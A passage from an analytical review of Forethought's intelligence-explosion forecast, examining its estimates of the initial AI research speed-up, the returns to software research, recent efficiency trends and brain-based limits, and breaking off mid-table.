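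In *AI 2027*, AI then takes another five months to become superintelligent in every cognitive field. If that stage amounts to four more years of progress, the total is ten years of progress in thirteen months. This is close to the ten years in twelve months that occurs in 18% of Forethought's runs, which is the source of the 20% figure. The authors call the calculation very rough, and the four years are an assumption. The scenario, which many readers considered extreme, is therefore within Forethought's range, but the comparison is too rough to show how far apart the two forecasts are.

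### Limitations and the readers' objections

Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They extrapolate smooth trends, so no run can include a new form of progress that only superhuman AI could discover, or a sudden end to progress soon after ASARA. They therefore expect they have underestimated the chances of both very large and very small explosions.

The simulation also leaves out how AI would improve software. It does not distinguish designing a new algorithm from generating better training data, and it represents everything AI can do with a single number. The authors do not think this biases the results in either direction. One LessWrong reader, who had worked on many of these kinds of software, was uncomfortable with combining them and wanted at least to separate efficiency from quality. The reader also noted that insights from today's systems may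 not carry over to systems ten or a hundred times as large, which a model with one measure of software cannot represent.

Another reader asked why the model held compute constant when compute would probably grow two- to fourfold a year during the explosion. Davidson estimated that tripling training compute would double the pace of progress, and that the extra compute for running AI might raise this to a tripling. Ten years of progress might then take six months instead of twelve. He expected a smaller effect on the total, perhaps eleven years of progress over the full twelve months, because progress slows fairly quickly once r falls below 1. That estimate depends on his assumptions about how r declines.

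Davidson's longest dispute was with the reader who found the model too detailed for its evidence. This reader expected that people who did not study the paper closely would overestimate the evidence behind the forecast, particularly since the opening included a promise to evaluate "exactly how dramatic" the explosion would be. Davidson removed the word "exactly" and decided to add more qualifications. He wrote that an earlier draft had included more caveats, but reviewers had found them excessive. He defended the simulation itself because without it he would understand less about what his own guesses imply, and other people could not try their own guesses in it.

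The same reader saw no evidence in the paper about the limits on how big an explosion could get. Davidson disagreed, pointing out that r may already be below 1, in which case the explosion would soon fade, and that ten years of progress would require efficiency gains of about ten orders of magnitude, more than many technologies have achieved in their entire history. These are good reasons to think an explosion could end early, but they don't establish how far software could improve if returns stayed high.

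Davidson largely conceded this point, accepting that the distance to the limits is far more uncertain than the simulation's range suggests and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. By his own account, then, the 18% chance of ten years of progress in one year is based on too narrow a range. However, he also doubted that r declines in a straight line, and accounting for that would lower the figure.

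## Expert estimates of the initial speed-up

Davidson and Houlden assume a range of 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up, with a median of 8. They could not measure it because no company has ever had 900 times its usual research labour, so they relied on the judgement of AI researchers and forecasters and on one calculation from the economics of research. The estimates they collected run from 5 to 417, and most are above 8.

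### Five researchers' answers

Two of the figures come from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a set of interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. In March 2024 the interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies had replaced each person at their company, and that the copies had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast. The copies had their own compute, and the rest of the company's compute kept growing as it had in recent years. The interviewees then estimated how long it would take to make the progress that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years. They also estimated how much particular improvements would help, such as bug-free experiments or better choices about which experiments to run.

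| Researcher | Years of normal progress and time needed | Speed-up in overall progress | Particular gains, multiplied together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 2 years; 10 in 4–5; 30 in 10 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 5 in 18 months | 3.3 | Mostly described in words |
| 3 | 60 in 3 years | 20 | 400 to 20,000 |
| 4 | 3 in 0.3 years; 10 in 3–4 | 10, falling to about 3 | 4 to 25, plus a gain described as massive |
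| 5 | 3 in 1 year; 10 in 1–2 | 3, rising to 5–10 | 1.4 to 1.5 |

Forethought summarised the overall answers as a speed-up of between 2 and 20. The geometric mean of the answers is about 5, or about 3.5 without the third researcher.

Most of the researchers thought the time it takes to run experiments would limit progress. One said a shortage of compute was already delaying experiments, so extra thinking would not help enormously. Small experiments depend more on how quickly someone can write the code, so faster coding would allow many more of them. But some methods work only at large scale. For instance, training on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

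The researchers also disagreed about how much better AI could choose experiments. One thought that competent people already choose about as well as noisy results allow. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that the copies might find more of those. One concern was that thousands of copies would create work for each other, such as reviewing each other's code, as engineers do in large companies.

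Davidson and Houlden doubled the mean of 5 to get a tenfold speed-up in software, since software accounts for half of normal progress. That would be right if compute contributed nothing, but in the question compute keeps growing as before and still supplies its usual half unit of progress. Software then has to supply the other 4.5 units instead of its usual half unit, which makes it 9 times as fast. The correction is proportionally larger for low answers. An overall speed-up of 2 means that software is 3 times as fast, while doubling gives 4.

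The second figure, 28, is harder to defend. Multiplying together each researcher's specific gains and taking the geometric mean across researchers gives 14, which Davidson and Houlden again doubled. But most of these gains apply only to the experimental part of a project. Forethought explains that making an experiment twice as fast might not make the project twice as fast, let alone the whole field. The mean also depends heavily on the third researcher. Leaving that person out lowers it from 14 to about 4, if the middle of each of their ranges is used as the estimate.

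Forethought found all five through its own professional contacts and considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

### Less compute for each researcher

In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) started by considering how much limited compute would slow down researchers who think faster. If researchers think 30 times as fast and the company has the same number of chips, they have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thought.

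The evidence that Davidson and Houlden describe as interviews with AI researchers was an informal Slack poll of six AI safety researchers. Their median answer was that with a tenth of their compute they would work at 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspected that work at leading companies depends more on compute, so they guessed 40% instead and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Thinking 30 times as fast at 22% effectiveness gives a speed-up of about 7. They estimated, by brainstorming, that having 30 times as many researchers would triple progress. Multiplying 7 by 3 gives the 21 that Davidson and Houlden cite.

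The poll's median would have given about 42. But the six expected ten times more compute to make them only 1.18 times as fast, so compute seems to matter more to them the scarcer it gets. A thirtyfold cut in compute could therefore slow them more than an extrapolation from a tenfold cut suggests. Kokotajlo and Lifland also thought that copies of one AI would share blind spots, and guessed that this would multiply progress by about 0.3 to 0.95. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 21 leaves this out. Including it would give about 10, unless the AI systems were as varied as the people they replaced.

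### Adding up particular gains

Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated the speed-up from a superhuman coder, an AI that matches a company's best programmer but works far faster and can run as many copies. People would still decide which experiments to run, but coding would take almost no time, so a company could give its most promising team all the chips for a while. Today, a team that received all the compute instead of a fifth might work only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With instant coding, it might work nearly five times as fast.

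They guessed that this flexibility was worth a factor of 1.5 to 3, averaged over a company's research. They also included smaller factors for cheaper experiments, less waste and more informative tests, and a penalty for lack of diversity. The product was 5.8, and they settled on 5.

The same method gave a speed-up of 417 for a superhuman AI researcher, which would match the best human at every part of the work. The largest new factors were for research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and interpret them. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought 417 was too high and used 25 in their forecast. Davidson and Houlden list 417 without mentioning 25, though they note that this AI would be more capable than ASARA.

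Multiplying many gains easily produces a large number. *When Decades Become Days*, Second Thoughts' commentary on *AI 2027*, describes how a 2,500-fold speed-up could come from choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times as much from each, avoiding bugs that waste half of them and using 25 times less compute. Any one of these would be a remarkable achievement. The gains may also overlap, since an experiment that a better researcher would never run doesn't need to be debugged or stopped early. This may be why the five interviewees' estimates came to a higher total when they were asked about each gain separately.

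In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* models with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts smaller speed-ups before full automation, the stage that includes the superhuman coder.

### A company with slower researchers

Losing research labour may be easier to imagine than gaining it. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute. NormalCorp has 4,000 employees and a year, while SlowCorp has a week and 800 employees, none better than the present median. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of its year.

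AutomatedCorp has 200,000 workers, all world-class, and the equivalent of 50 years to work. Greenblatt argues that if moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp speeds up progress at least tenfold, moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should speed it up by about as much or more. His best guess is around 20 times. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why extra labour stops helping at about the level that companies happen to have now.

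One possible explanation is that companies have adjusted their staff to their compute. Greenblatt gives the example of a farm, where losing most of the water ruins the wheat harvest but having a hundred times more water hardly improves it. He doubts that labour and compute both matter only within a narrow range in research, because compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and both still matter. But Davidson and Houlden point out that this growth did not increase the number of experiments at the largest scale, since the largest models grew too. If those experiments are what limits progress, the history of compute is weak evidence of what happens when labour grows and compute does not.

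A week may also be unfairly short for a human company, which has to start projects and get people up to speed. Greenblatt accepts this and suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks. He also points out that losing the few best researchers may hurt more than having many more of them would help.

Davidson and Houlden conclude from this argument only that the speed-up might be large, without estimating its size. Greenblatt's figure of 20 would be too high for ASARA because his AI workers are better, faster and more numerous. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that raising every researcher to the level of the best would speed up progress by a factor of 2.5. Dividing 20 by 2.5, and then by 1.5 to adjust for speed and numbers using Davidson and Houlden's formula, gives a speed-up of about 5.

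### The formula

Davidson and Houlden's last estimate is the speed-up of 15 from their economic formula, which applies the penalty for working in parallel only to the number of researchers, since faster thinking does not put more people in each other's way:

30^0.3 × 30^0.5 ≈ 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

The equation in the simulation does not distinguish between faster researchers and more researchers. If all 900 times as much labour counts as parallel labour, the speed-up is 900^0.3, or about 7.7, close to the median of 8. The two calculations are compatible only if thinking 30 times as fast helps more than having 30 times as many researchers. By the first formula, it helps as much as having about 290 times as many. ASARA would then be equivalent to 30 × 290, or 8,700, times as much parallel labour, and 8,700^0.3 is again about 15.

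The formula is also less independent of the Slack poll than it looks. If researchers with a tenth of the compute work 40% as fast, compute has a weight of 0.4 and labour a weight of 0.6. Setting α to 0.6 instead of 0.5 in the formula raises the speed-up from 15 to 26. The estimates of 21 and 15 therefore come from much the same calculation, with different guesses about the importance of compute. Both assume that labour can keep making up for scarce compute, which statistical estimates of compute bottlenecks put in doubt.

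### Why the median is 8

Davidson and Houlden set their estimate of the initial speed-up below most of their figures to "err conservative", because earlier AI systems may already have found many of the easy improvements.

They do not calculate the size of this deduction, but their median inputs allow a rough check. If progress slows by about 16% with each doubling of software, a drop from 15 to 8 takes about 3.6 extra doublings, or eleven months of software progress at the 2020–2024 pace. If earlier AI systems added more than that to what people would have achieved anyway, the median should be below 8 for a starting figure of 15.

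The starting figures may be too high as well:

| Basis | Figure listed by Davidson and Houlden | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Five researchers, overall answers | 10 | 9 |
| Five researchers, particular gains multiplied | 28 | 27, or about 6 without one person |
| Six-person poll about compute | 21 | About 10 if copies share blind spots |
| Particular gains from a superhuman coder | 5 | 5 |
| Particular gains from a superhuman researcher | 417 | 25, for an AI better than ASARA |
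| Company with slower researchers | None | About 5 |
| Economic formula | 15 | 7.7 if all labour is parallel |

Most of the adjusted figures for ASARA lie between 5 and 10. The adjustments are debatable and nearly all lower the estimates, whereas the poll's unadjusted median would have supported a higher figure. Still, 8 looks more like a central estimate than a conservative one, and it makes little allowance for the improvements that earlier AI would use up.

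The forecast does not depend heavily on the estimate of the initial speed-up. Doubling every value in the range would raise the chance of three years of progress in one year from 57% to roughly 65%, and halving every value would lower it to about 50%, according to a calculation from the simulation's published rule.

The seven estimates are not independent evidence. The 10 and the 28 came from the same five interviews, which Kokotajlo and Lifland also used to support their 25, along with a poll of eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Lifland co-wrote two of the sources and commented on drafts of both Forethought papers, and Greenblatt commented on Davidson and Houlden's. The figures agree partly because a small group of people read each other's work. Everyone was also guessing about a situation far from their experience, and the interviews took place before there was much measured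 evidence of how AI affects research inside companies.

### Later surveys

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports later interviews on related questions with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then takes over more of the research. They disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading companies.

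This makes it more likely that five people from AI companies gave higher answers than the wider field would. But Field and colleagues defined ASARA only as AI that contributes meaningfully to developing leading models, so their interviews cannot be used to check an estimate for 900 times the labour. The people who agreed to talk, out of 182 invited, may also have been particularly interested in the subject.

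AI companies' staff have been reluctant to name a figure in public. In a 2026 statement that Clark reproduced in his newsletter, employees of several AI companies and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence warned that automated research could accelerate progress beyond human control. They said it was hard to predict exactly how much faster progress would be.

In a survey from August 2025, METR (2025), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight people with experience in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records on other subjects. They estimated the chance that, within some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as much as it had in the six years from 2018. Overall progress would have to be three times as fast as usual, which would require software to improve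 five times as fast if compute kept growing normally. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

These figures include the chance that AI will not be able to automate research in time. METR therefore also asked for forecasts that assumed AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. The experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration above 50% only under the stronger condition that a panel of specialists agreed AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even then.

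That condition is the closest to Davidson and Houlden's scenario. The experts' answer fits Davidson and Houlden's range, about two thirds of which is above a fivefold software speed-up. But the survey does not specify how many AI researchers there would be or how fast they would think. METR calls it a pilot and warns that some of the averages are fragile, because participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

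## Historical data on returns to AI research

The returns to research (r) affect the forecast more than the initial speed-up does, and past progress offers some evidence of how large they are. If software efficiency doubles every nine months while the number of researchers doubles every thirteen, efficiency doubles about 1.4 times (13 ÷ 9) for each doubling of researchers. Forethought starts from an estimate of this kind for computer vision and adjusts it five times to reach its median estimate of 1.2 for r.

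### Comparing two growth rates

The calculation uses the first equation of Forethought's simulation, which goes back to a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Written as a growth rate, it is:

growth rate of A = θ · I^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of efficiency, I is the research input and θ is a constant. If A and I both grow at steady rates, the gain from more research and the loss from harder problems must cancel out, which happens when λ times the growth rate of I equals β times the growth rate of A. Therefore:

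r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of I

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this division of growth rates the naive method and show that its estimates can be badly wrong. For Stockfish, an open-source chess program, they had 255 data points on efficiency between 2013 and 2024 and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the naive method gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the formula to all the data gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The naive method assumes steady growth, but Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a neural network.

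### What Epoch measured in computer vision

No such detailed record exists for most AI research. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress, from an earlier Epoch study of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months. To measure research input, they counted the unique authors on papers that OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications, lists under both computer vision and deep learning. Their figures imply that the number of authors grew by about 90% a year.

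The naive method gives an r of 1.45. Erdil and colleagues also used a Bayesian method, which starts from a very wide range of possible values and narrows it with the data. This gave a median of 1.44 and a 90% interval from 0.82 to 2.42. They applied the same method to three other kinds of software:

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | r (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
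| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but three of the intervals include values below 1. Forethought considers the computer vision data the best available. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an r of 1.25 for software, but this figure comes from the same study and so is not independent support.

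The interval for computer vision is probably too narrow. Erdil and colleagues used a fixed doubling time of nine months, although its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes. The naive method would give an r of 3.3 for a doubling time of 4 months and 0.5 for 25 months.

Counting authors is also a rough way to measure research effort. Applying deep learning to computer vision was a new field in 2012, so its number of researchers grew quickly from a small base. Many useful ideas came from outside that field. If the people who contributed to progress formed a larger group that grew by only 30% a year, r would be about 3.5.

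Erdil and colleagues think a measure of research input should at least predict progress better than the assumption that research has no effect. The standard data on researchers and productivity in the US economy do not clearly pass this test, even with 66 data points. The test cannot be run for computer vision because only one growth rate is available.

### Forethought's upward adjustments

Davidson and Houlden adjust the figure of 1.4 because it covers only training efficiency and comes from a period when compute was growing. The table's last column shows how often r would exceed 1 at each stage if the estimate could be up to three times too high or too low, the range they use for their final value.

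| Adjustment | Multiplier | r | Share of range above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | | 1.4 | 65% |
| Better capabilities | 2 | 2.8 | 97% |
| Post-training improvements | 1.45 | 4 | 100% |
| Fixed compute for experiments | 0.75 | 3 | 100% |
| Fixed scale of hardware | 0.56 | 1.7 | 74% |
| Worsening returns before ASARA | 0.7 | 1.2 | 58% |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6. In a log-uniform distribution over this range, 58% of the probability is above 1 (ln(3.6 ÷ 1) ÷ ln(3.6 ÷ 0.4) = 1.28 ÷ 2.20). A 10% change in the median would move this share by about four percentage points.

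The final estimate is close to the original only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. The first two adjustments together multiply r by 2.9, and the other three together multiply it by 0.3.

The largest upward adjustment doubles r because a developer can use more efficient training to build a more capable model. Davidson and Houlden estimate how many doublings in the number of AI workers would be as useful as one doubling of training efficiency. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. They give more weight to the experiments and settle on 2.

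This is probably the most important number in the chain and one of the hardest to check. If a doubling of training efficiency were worth only one doubling of the workforce, the final r would be 0.6, and only about a quarter of the range would be above 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Davidson and Eth, make this simpler assumption in their own calculation but call it potentially questionable. They also give a reason for a higher value, which is that perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius.

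The multiplier of 1.45 for post-training improvements has less support. Davidson and Houlden do not derive it, but it is about the same as the ratio of the doubling time for training efficiency alone (eight or nine months) to the doubling time they assume once post-training is included (six months). Eth and Davidson cite an analysis that provides one basis for such an increase. It found that individual post-training techniques often improved performance on particular tasks by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally by as much as a roughly hundredfold increase would.

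Those gains are real progress, but counting them in the output without counting the researchers who produced them in the input makes r too high. The adjustment also combines improvements to language models with a count of computer vision authors. Davidson and Houlden themselves mention that post-training may run into steeply diminishing returns unless developers also improve the underlying model.

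### Compute grew alongside labour

The main statistical objection to these estimates is the one that Eth and Davidson partly conceded in March, that some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from their growing supply of chips. The equations in Forethought's simulation show how large this error could be:

growth of software ÷ growth of labour = r × (1 + (1 − α)/α × growth of compute ÷ growth of labour)

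α is the weight on labour, which Davidson and Houlden set at 0.5. If compute and labour grow at the same rate, the expression in brackets is 2, and the historical ratio is twice the value of r that would apply with fixed compute.

Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter, from 4 to 3. By their own equations, this is right if compute for experiments grew a third as fast as labour. They keep the reduction small because they think the most important experiments are the largest ones, and that the number of these has not risen. The final r would be about 1.6 if they are entirely right, since no reduction would be necessary, and about 0.8 if useful compute grew as fast as labour. But if progress depends on a few very large experiments, extra labour may be a poor substitute for compute.

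The reduction in r from 3 to 1.7 accounts for the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware used to bring. OpenAI measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. That amount fell by a factor of 44 by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Since this measure holds performance constant, it leaves out gains that appear only in larger models. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply r by 9/16, the ratio of Epoch's doubling time to OpenAI's. The two studies also differ in method and period, so scale may not explain the whole difference in doubling times.

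Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the effect of scale directly. They wanted to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of training language models that Epoch estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten. A survey of other research added less than another factor of ten, so they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

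Much of the remaining gain seems to come from inventions that help larger models more. The most important is the Transformer, the design behind current language models. An older design, the LSTM, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the compute developers were using in 2017 gives a difference of about 77 times. The Transformer's advantage grew this much because developers trained larger models, without any further discoveries.

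At 2023 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. They also find that the measured pace of progress depends on the starting point. Progress can look exponential relative to an LSTM but disappear relative to a Transformer.

If r should reflect only the gains available at small scale, the deduction for hardware scale is too small. A hundredfold gain is 46% of a 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, so Davidson and Houlden would have to multiply by at most 0.46, bringing the final r down to 1 or less. But this adjustment is probably too pessimistic. In Forethought's scenario the stock of chips is fixed but very large, so another invention like the Transformer would bring its full benefit at once. Gundlach and colleagues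 also extrapolate from models with at most 29 million parameters, and they leave out better training data because the estimates are too uncertain.

This result is a more serious problem for the method. If two inventions and growing compute produced most of the measured gains, the number of researchers may explain little of the progress, and dividing one growth rate by the other would be a poor way to estimate what additional researchers could achieve.

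### Worsening returns and the final range

The last reduction, from 1.7 to 1.2, accounts for improvements that people and weaker AI systems will find before ASARA arrives. Davidson and Houlden assume that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limits and that r falls by a tenth of its starting value with each order of magnitude of improvement. At one order of magnitude every two years, software would improve by three orders of magnitude by 2030, and r would fall by 0.5. Returns diminish faster in most fields than in software. Erdil and colleagues estimate an r of about 0.25 for the US economy.

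This step depends on when ASARA arrives. If it came two years earlier, r would be nearly 1.4. The step also uses a distance to the limits that is inconsistent with the simulation, which puts the limits 11 orders of magnitude beyond ASARA, and so 14 beyond the starting point. With the simulation's distance, r would fall only to about 1.3.

Davidson and Houlden do not explain why they chose a factor of three in each direction for the final range, but the choice is reasonable. If each of the five adjustments could independently be wrong by a factor of 1.5, combining these errors with Erdil and colleagues' interval would give a factor of about 2.9. However, the errors may not be independent, and the original interval leaves out the uncertainty about the nine months.

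### Counting only efficiency

Davidson and Houlden also estimate r from efficiency alone, because the value of better capabilities is so speculative. For this estimate, they count software as doubling only when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally capable AI.

They start again from an r of 1.4 and convert training efficiency into running efficiency. A fourfold gain in training efficiency reduces the compute needed to run a model by a factor of two to four. The reduction is twofold if developers save training compute by halving both the size of the model and the amount of training data, since only the size affects the compute needed to run it. This conversion lowers r to about 1. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 because developers can also reduce running compute in other ways, such as training a small model to imitate a large one, storing numbers less precisely or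 sending easy tasks to smaller models. They conclude that r is still fairly likely to be above 1.

But this check omits all three deductions made in the main estimate. Compute would be just as fixed, and the easy improvements just as depleted, if AI only became more efficient to run. Multiplying by the same 0.3 gives an r between 0.3 and 0.6. With the same deductions applied, the feedback loop accelerates only if better capabilities are worth considerably more than additional copies.

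### Ho and Whitfill's estimates

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an Epoch AI newsletter article, Ho and Whitfill (2025) repeated the calculation for computer vision and reinforcement learning and added language models. They describe their measure of research as the number of papers, while Chan and colleagues describe it as the number of unique authors.

The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) include values well below 1, while the interval for language models (1.07 to 3.21) starts just above 1. Chan and colleagues use these figures to project how quickly progress would accelerate. But Gundlach and colleagues' findings apply most directly to the result for language models.

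Ho and Whitfill have little confidence in their own data. A count of language-model papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, an important part of the Transformer that came from computer vision. Their measure of progress is an average growth rate, so they must assume that software improved at a constant pace, although reasoning models may have sped up progress. The individual estimates of λ and β are also implausible. According to Chan and colleagues, λ averages 1.40 across the three fields, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden assume 0.6. Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either value.

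As an alternative to counting papers, they looked at OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models grew about threefold. To combine compute and labour, they weighted each by its share of research spending. In 2024 OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which makes compute 59% of the total. Counting only research staff, and including their shares in the company and a broader set of research costs, raises it to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used 67%. With continuous growth rates, the calculation is:

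λ/β = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is the return when compute and labour grow together. With fixed compute, only labour's third of the research input can grow, so r falls to about 0.32. The same correction divides the estimates from papers by three, which puts all their central values below 1. Forethought's upward adjustments for capabilities and post-training would raise 0.32 to only about 0.9, before any deduction for worsening returns.

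The OpenAI figures have their own bias, because they leave out academic research, which the company also uses. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge this but add that outside ideas may be less useful if nobody has tested them in very large models.

They conclude that more analysis of the existing data will not settle much and propose experiments instead. One would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how many software improvements they find. Another would test whether algorithms discovered in small training runs also work in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind when they compared designs at different scales, but they used very small models. Few organisations have enough compute to test an algorithm at the largest scale, which takes as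 much as training a leading model. Other experiments would measure how much software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, a software intelligence explosion would be less likely, although AI might also learn to produce better data.

### The recent pace of software progress

The simulation also uses the growth of efficiency to set the pace of software progress before ASARA. Davidson and Houlden assume that software doubles every three months, which is half the doubling time of six months they estimate for training efficiency, including post-training improvements. Eth and Davidson had also arrived at six months in March, by choosing a figure roughly midway between Epoch's estimate of eight months for training language models and an informal estimate that the cost of running them halved every 3.6 months. The 3.6-month figure includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit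 margins.

Several newer publications give estimates that can be compared with the six months. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of algorithmic efficiency at two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress from models' scores on many tests, and Chan and colleagues take a doubling time of 4.5 months from it. The paper also includes a rougher check, using a method it calls quite unreliable, in which the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* quotes an estimate of how much algorithms reduced the cost of running open models with a fixed score on a set of difficult science questions.

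| Source | What became more efficient | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Training, including post-training gains | 6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Training of language models | 7.6 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Training | 4.6 to 12 |
| Chan and colleagues | Training, judged by test scores | 4.5 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Running open models | 7.1 (4.4 to 19) |

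Six months is well within this spread. The 4.5-month estimate may be the best comparison, because the test scores of finished models should reflect much of the gain from post-training. The estimate for running costs comes from only two tests and a small set of open models over a short period. The range from 4.6 to 12 months adds little information, since it closely matches the uncertainty that Epoch reported around its original eight months.

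Gundlach and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill that suggests a slower pace. Whitfill argues that Epoch overstated progress about tenfold because the models that looked more efficient also tended to be larger. If so, training efficiency grew about 2,200-fold between 2012 and 2023 instead of 22,000-fold, and doubled about every twelve months instead of nine.

An error in the three-month assumption would not matter much on its own, because the forecast measures progress in years at the recent pace. If software had been doubling every 2.25 months, as Chan and colleagues' figure implies, it would double a third more often after ASARA, but a normal year would also contain a third more doublings. According to a calculation from the published rule, a run with the other inputs at their medians and the ceiling still 11 years away would produce about 4.4 years of progress in twelve months with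 either doubling time, though each of those years would be a larger improvement with the shorter one.

The pace of efficiency gains matters more for the assumption that software accounts for half of AI progress. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training compute at about fivefold a year. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, software contributed 53% of AI progress, close to Forethought's half. If it only doubled each year, software contributed 30%. Software would then have to improve ten times as fast as before, rather than six, to fit three years of AI progress into one. About 42% of the assumed range for the initial speed-up is above ten, compared with 60% above six.

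An error in the estimated pace of progress could also make the estimate of r wrong. If efficiency had doubled every twelve months instead of nine while the number of researchers grew as assumed, r would fall from 1.2 to 0.9, and the chance that it exceeds 1 would fall from 58% to 45%. Shortening the six-month doubling time to 4.5 months would raise r to 1.6 and the chance to 71%, but only if the number of researchers had not also grown faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites staff growth of roughly 140% a year at AI companies since ChatGPT, compared with about 90% for computer vision authors in the earlier data. At those rates, labour would have grown about 37% faster and software 33% faster, which leaves r close to 1.2.

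## Comparison with the human brain as a guide to the limits of software

However high r is when ASARA arrives, software can't improve forever, just as no program will ever give a pocket calculator the abilities of a top human expert. Davidson and Houlden estimate how much room is left by comparing ASARA with the human brain. They estimate how much less efficiently ASARA would learn than a person, and how far a better learner could surpass a person. Combining the two, they put the limits 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond ASARA. The range matters mainly for the forecast of ten years of progress in one year.

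The limits of software probably lie well above the level of the human brain. Eth and Davidson argued in March that humans are presumably just the first life form on Earth intelligent enough to do science and engineering, not the most intelligent one possible.

### From ASARA to human learning

Davidson and Houlden assume the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so learning up to that age takes a person about 10²⁴ operations. They assume a developer would train ASARA with 10²⁸ operations, a tenth of what Epoch thinks the largest AI company could manage by the end of the decade. ASARA would then need 10,000 times as much computation as a person to learn its job.

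The comparison also requires ASARA to do as much useful research per operation as a human expert's brain. This requirement fits the definition of ASARA. A company that performs 10²⁸ operations over about four months is performing 10²¹ a second. If it then runs ASARA on the same chips, it has the equivalent of a million people. For a company with 1,000 human researchers, that is 1,000 per researcher, which is close to the 900 in the definition.

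Both the training compute and the brain's computing power are very uncertain, so Davidson and Houlden widen their estimate of the gap to a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. They don't count the computation involved in evolving the brain. That seems right for this purpose, because evolution produced the brain's learning algorithm, and finding better algorithms is what ASARA would do.

### Gains beyond the brain

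Davidson and Houlden then list seven ways in which AI could learn more efficiently than a person:

| Source of gain | Reason | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
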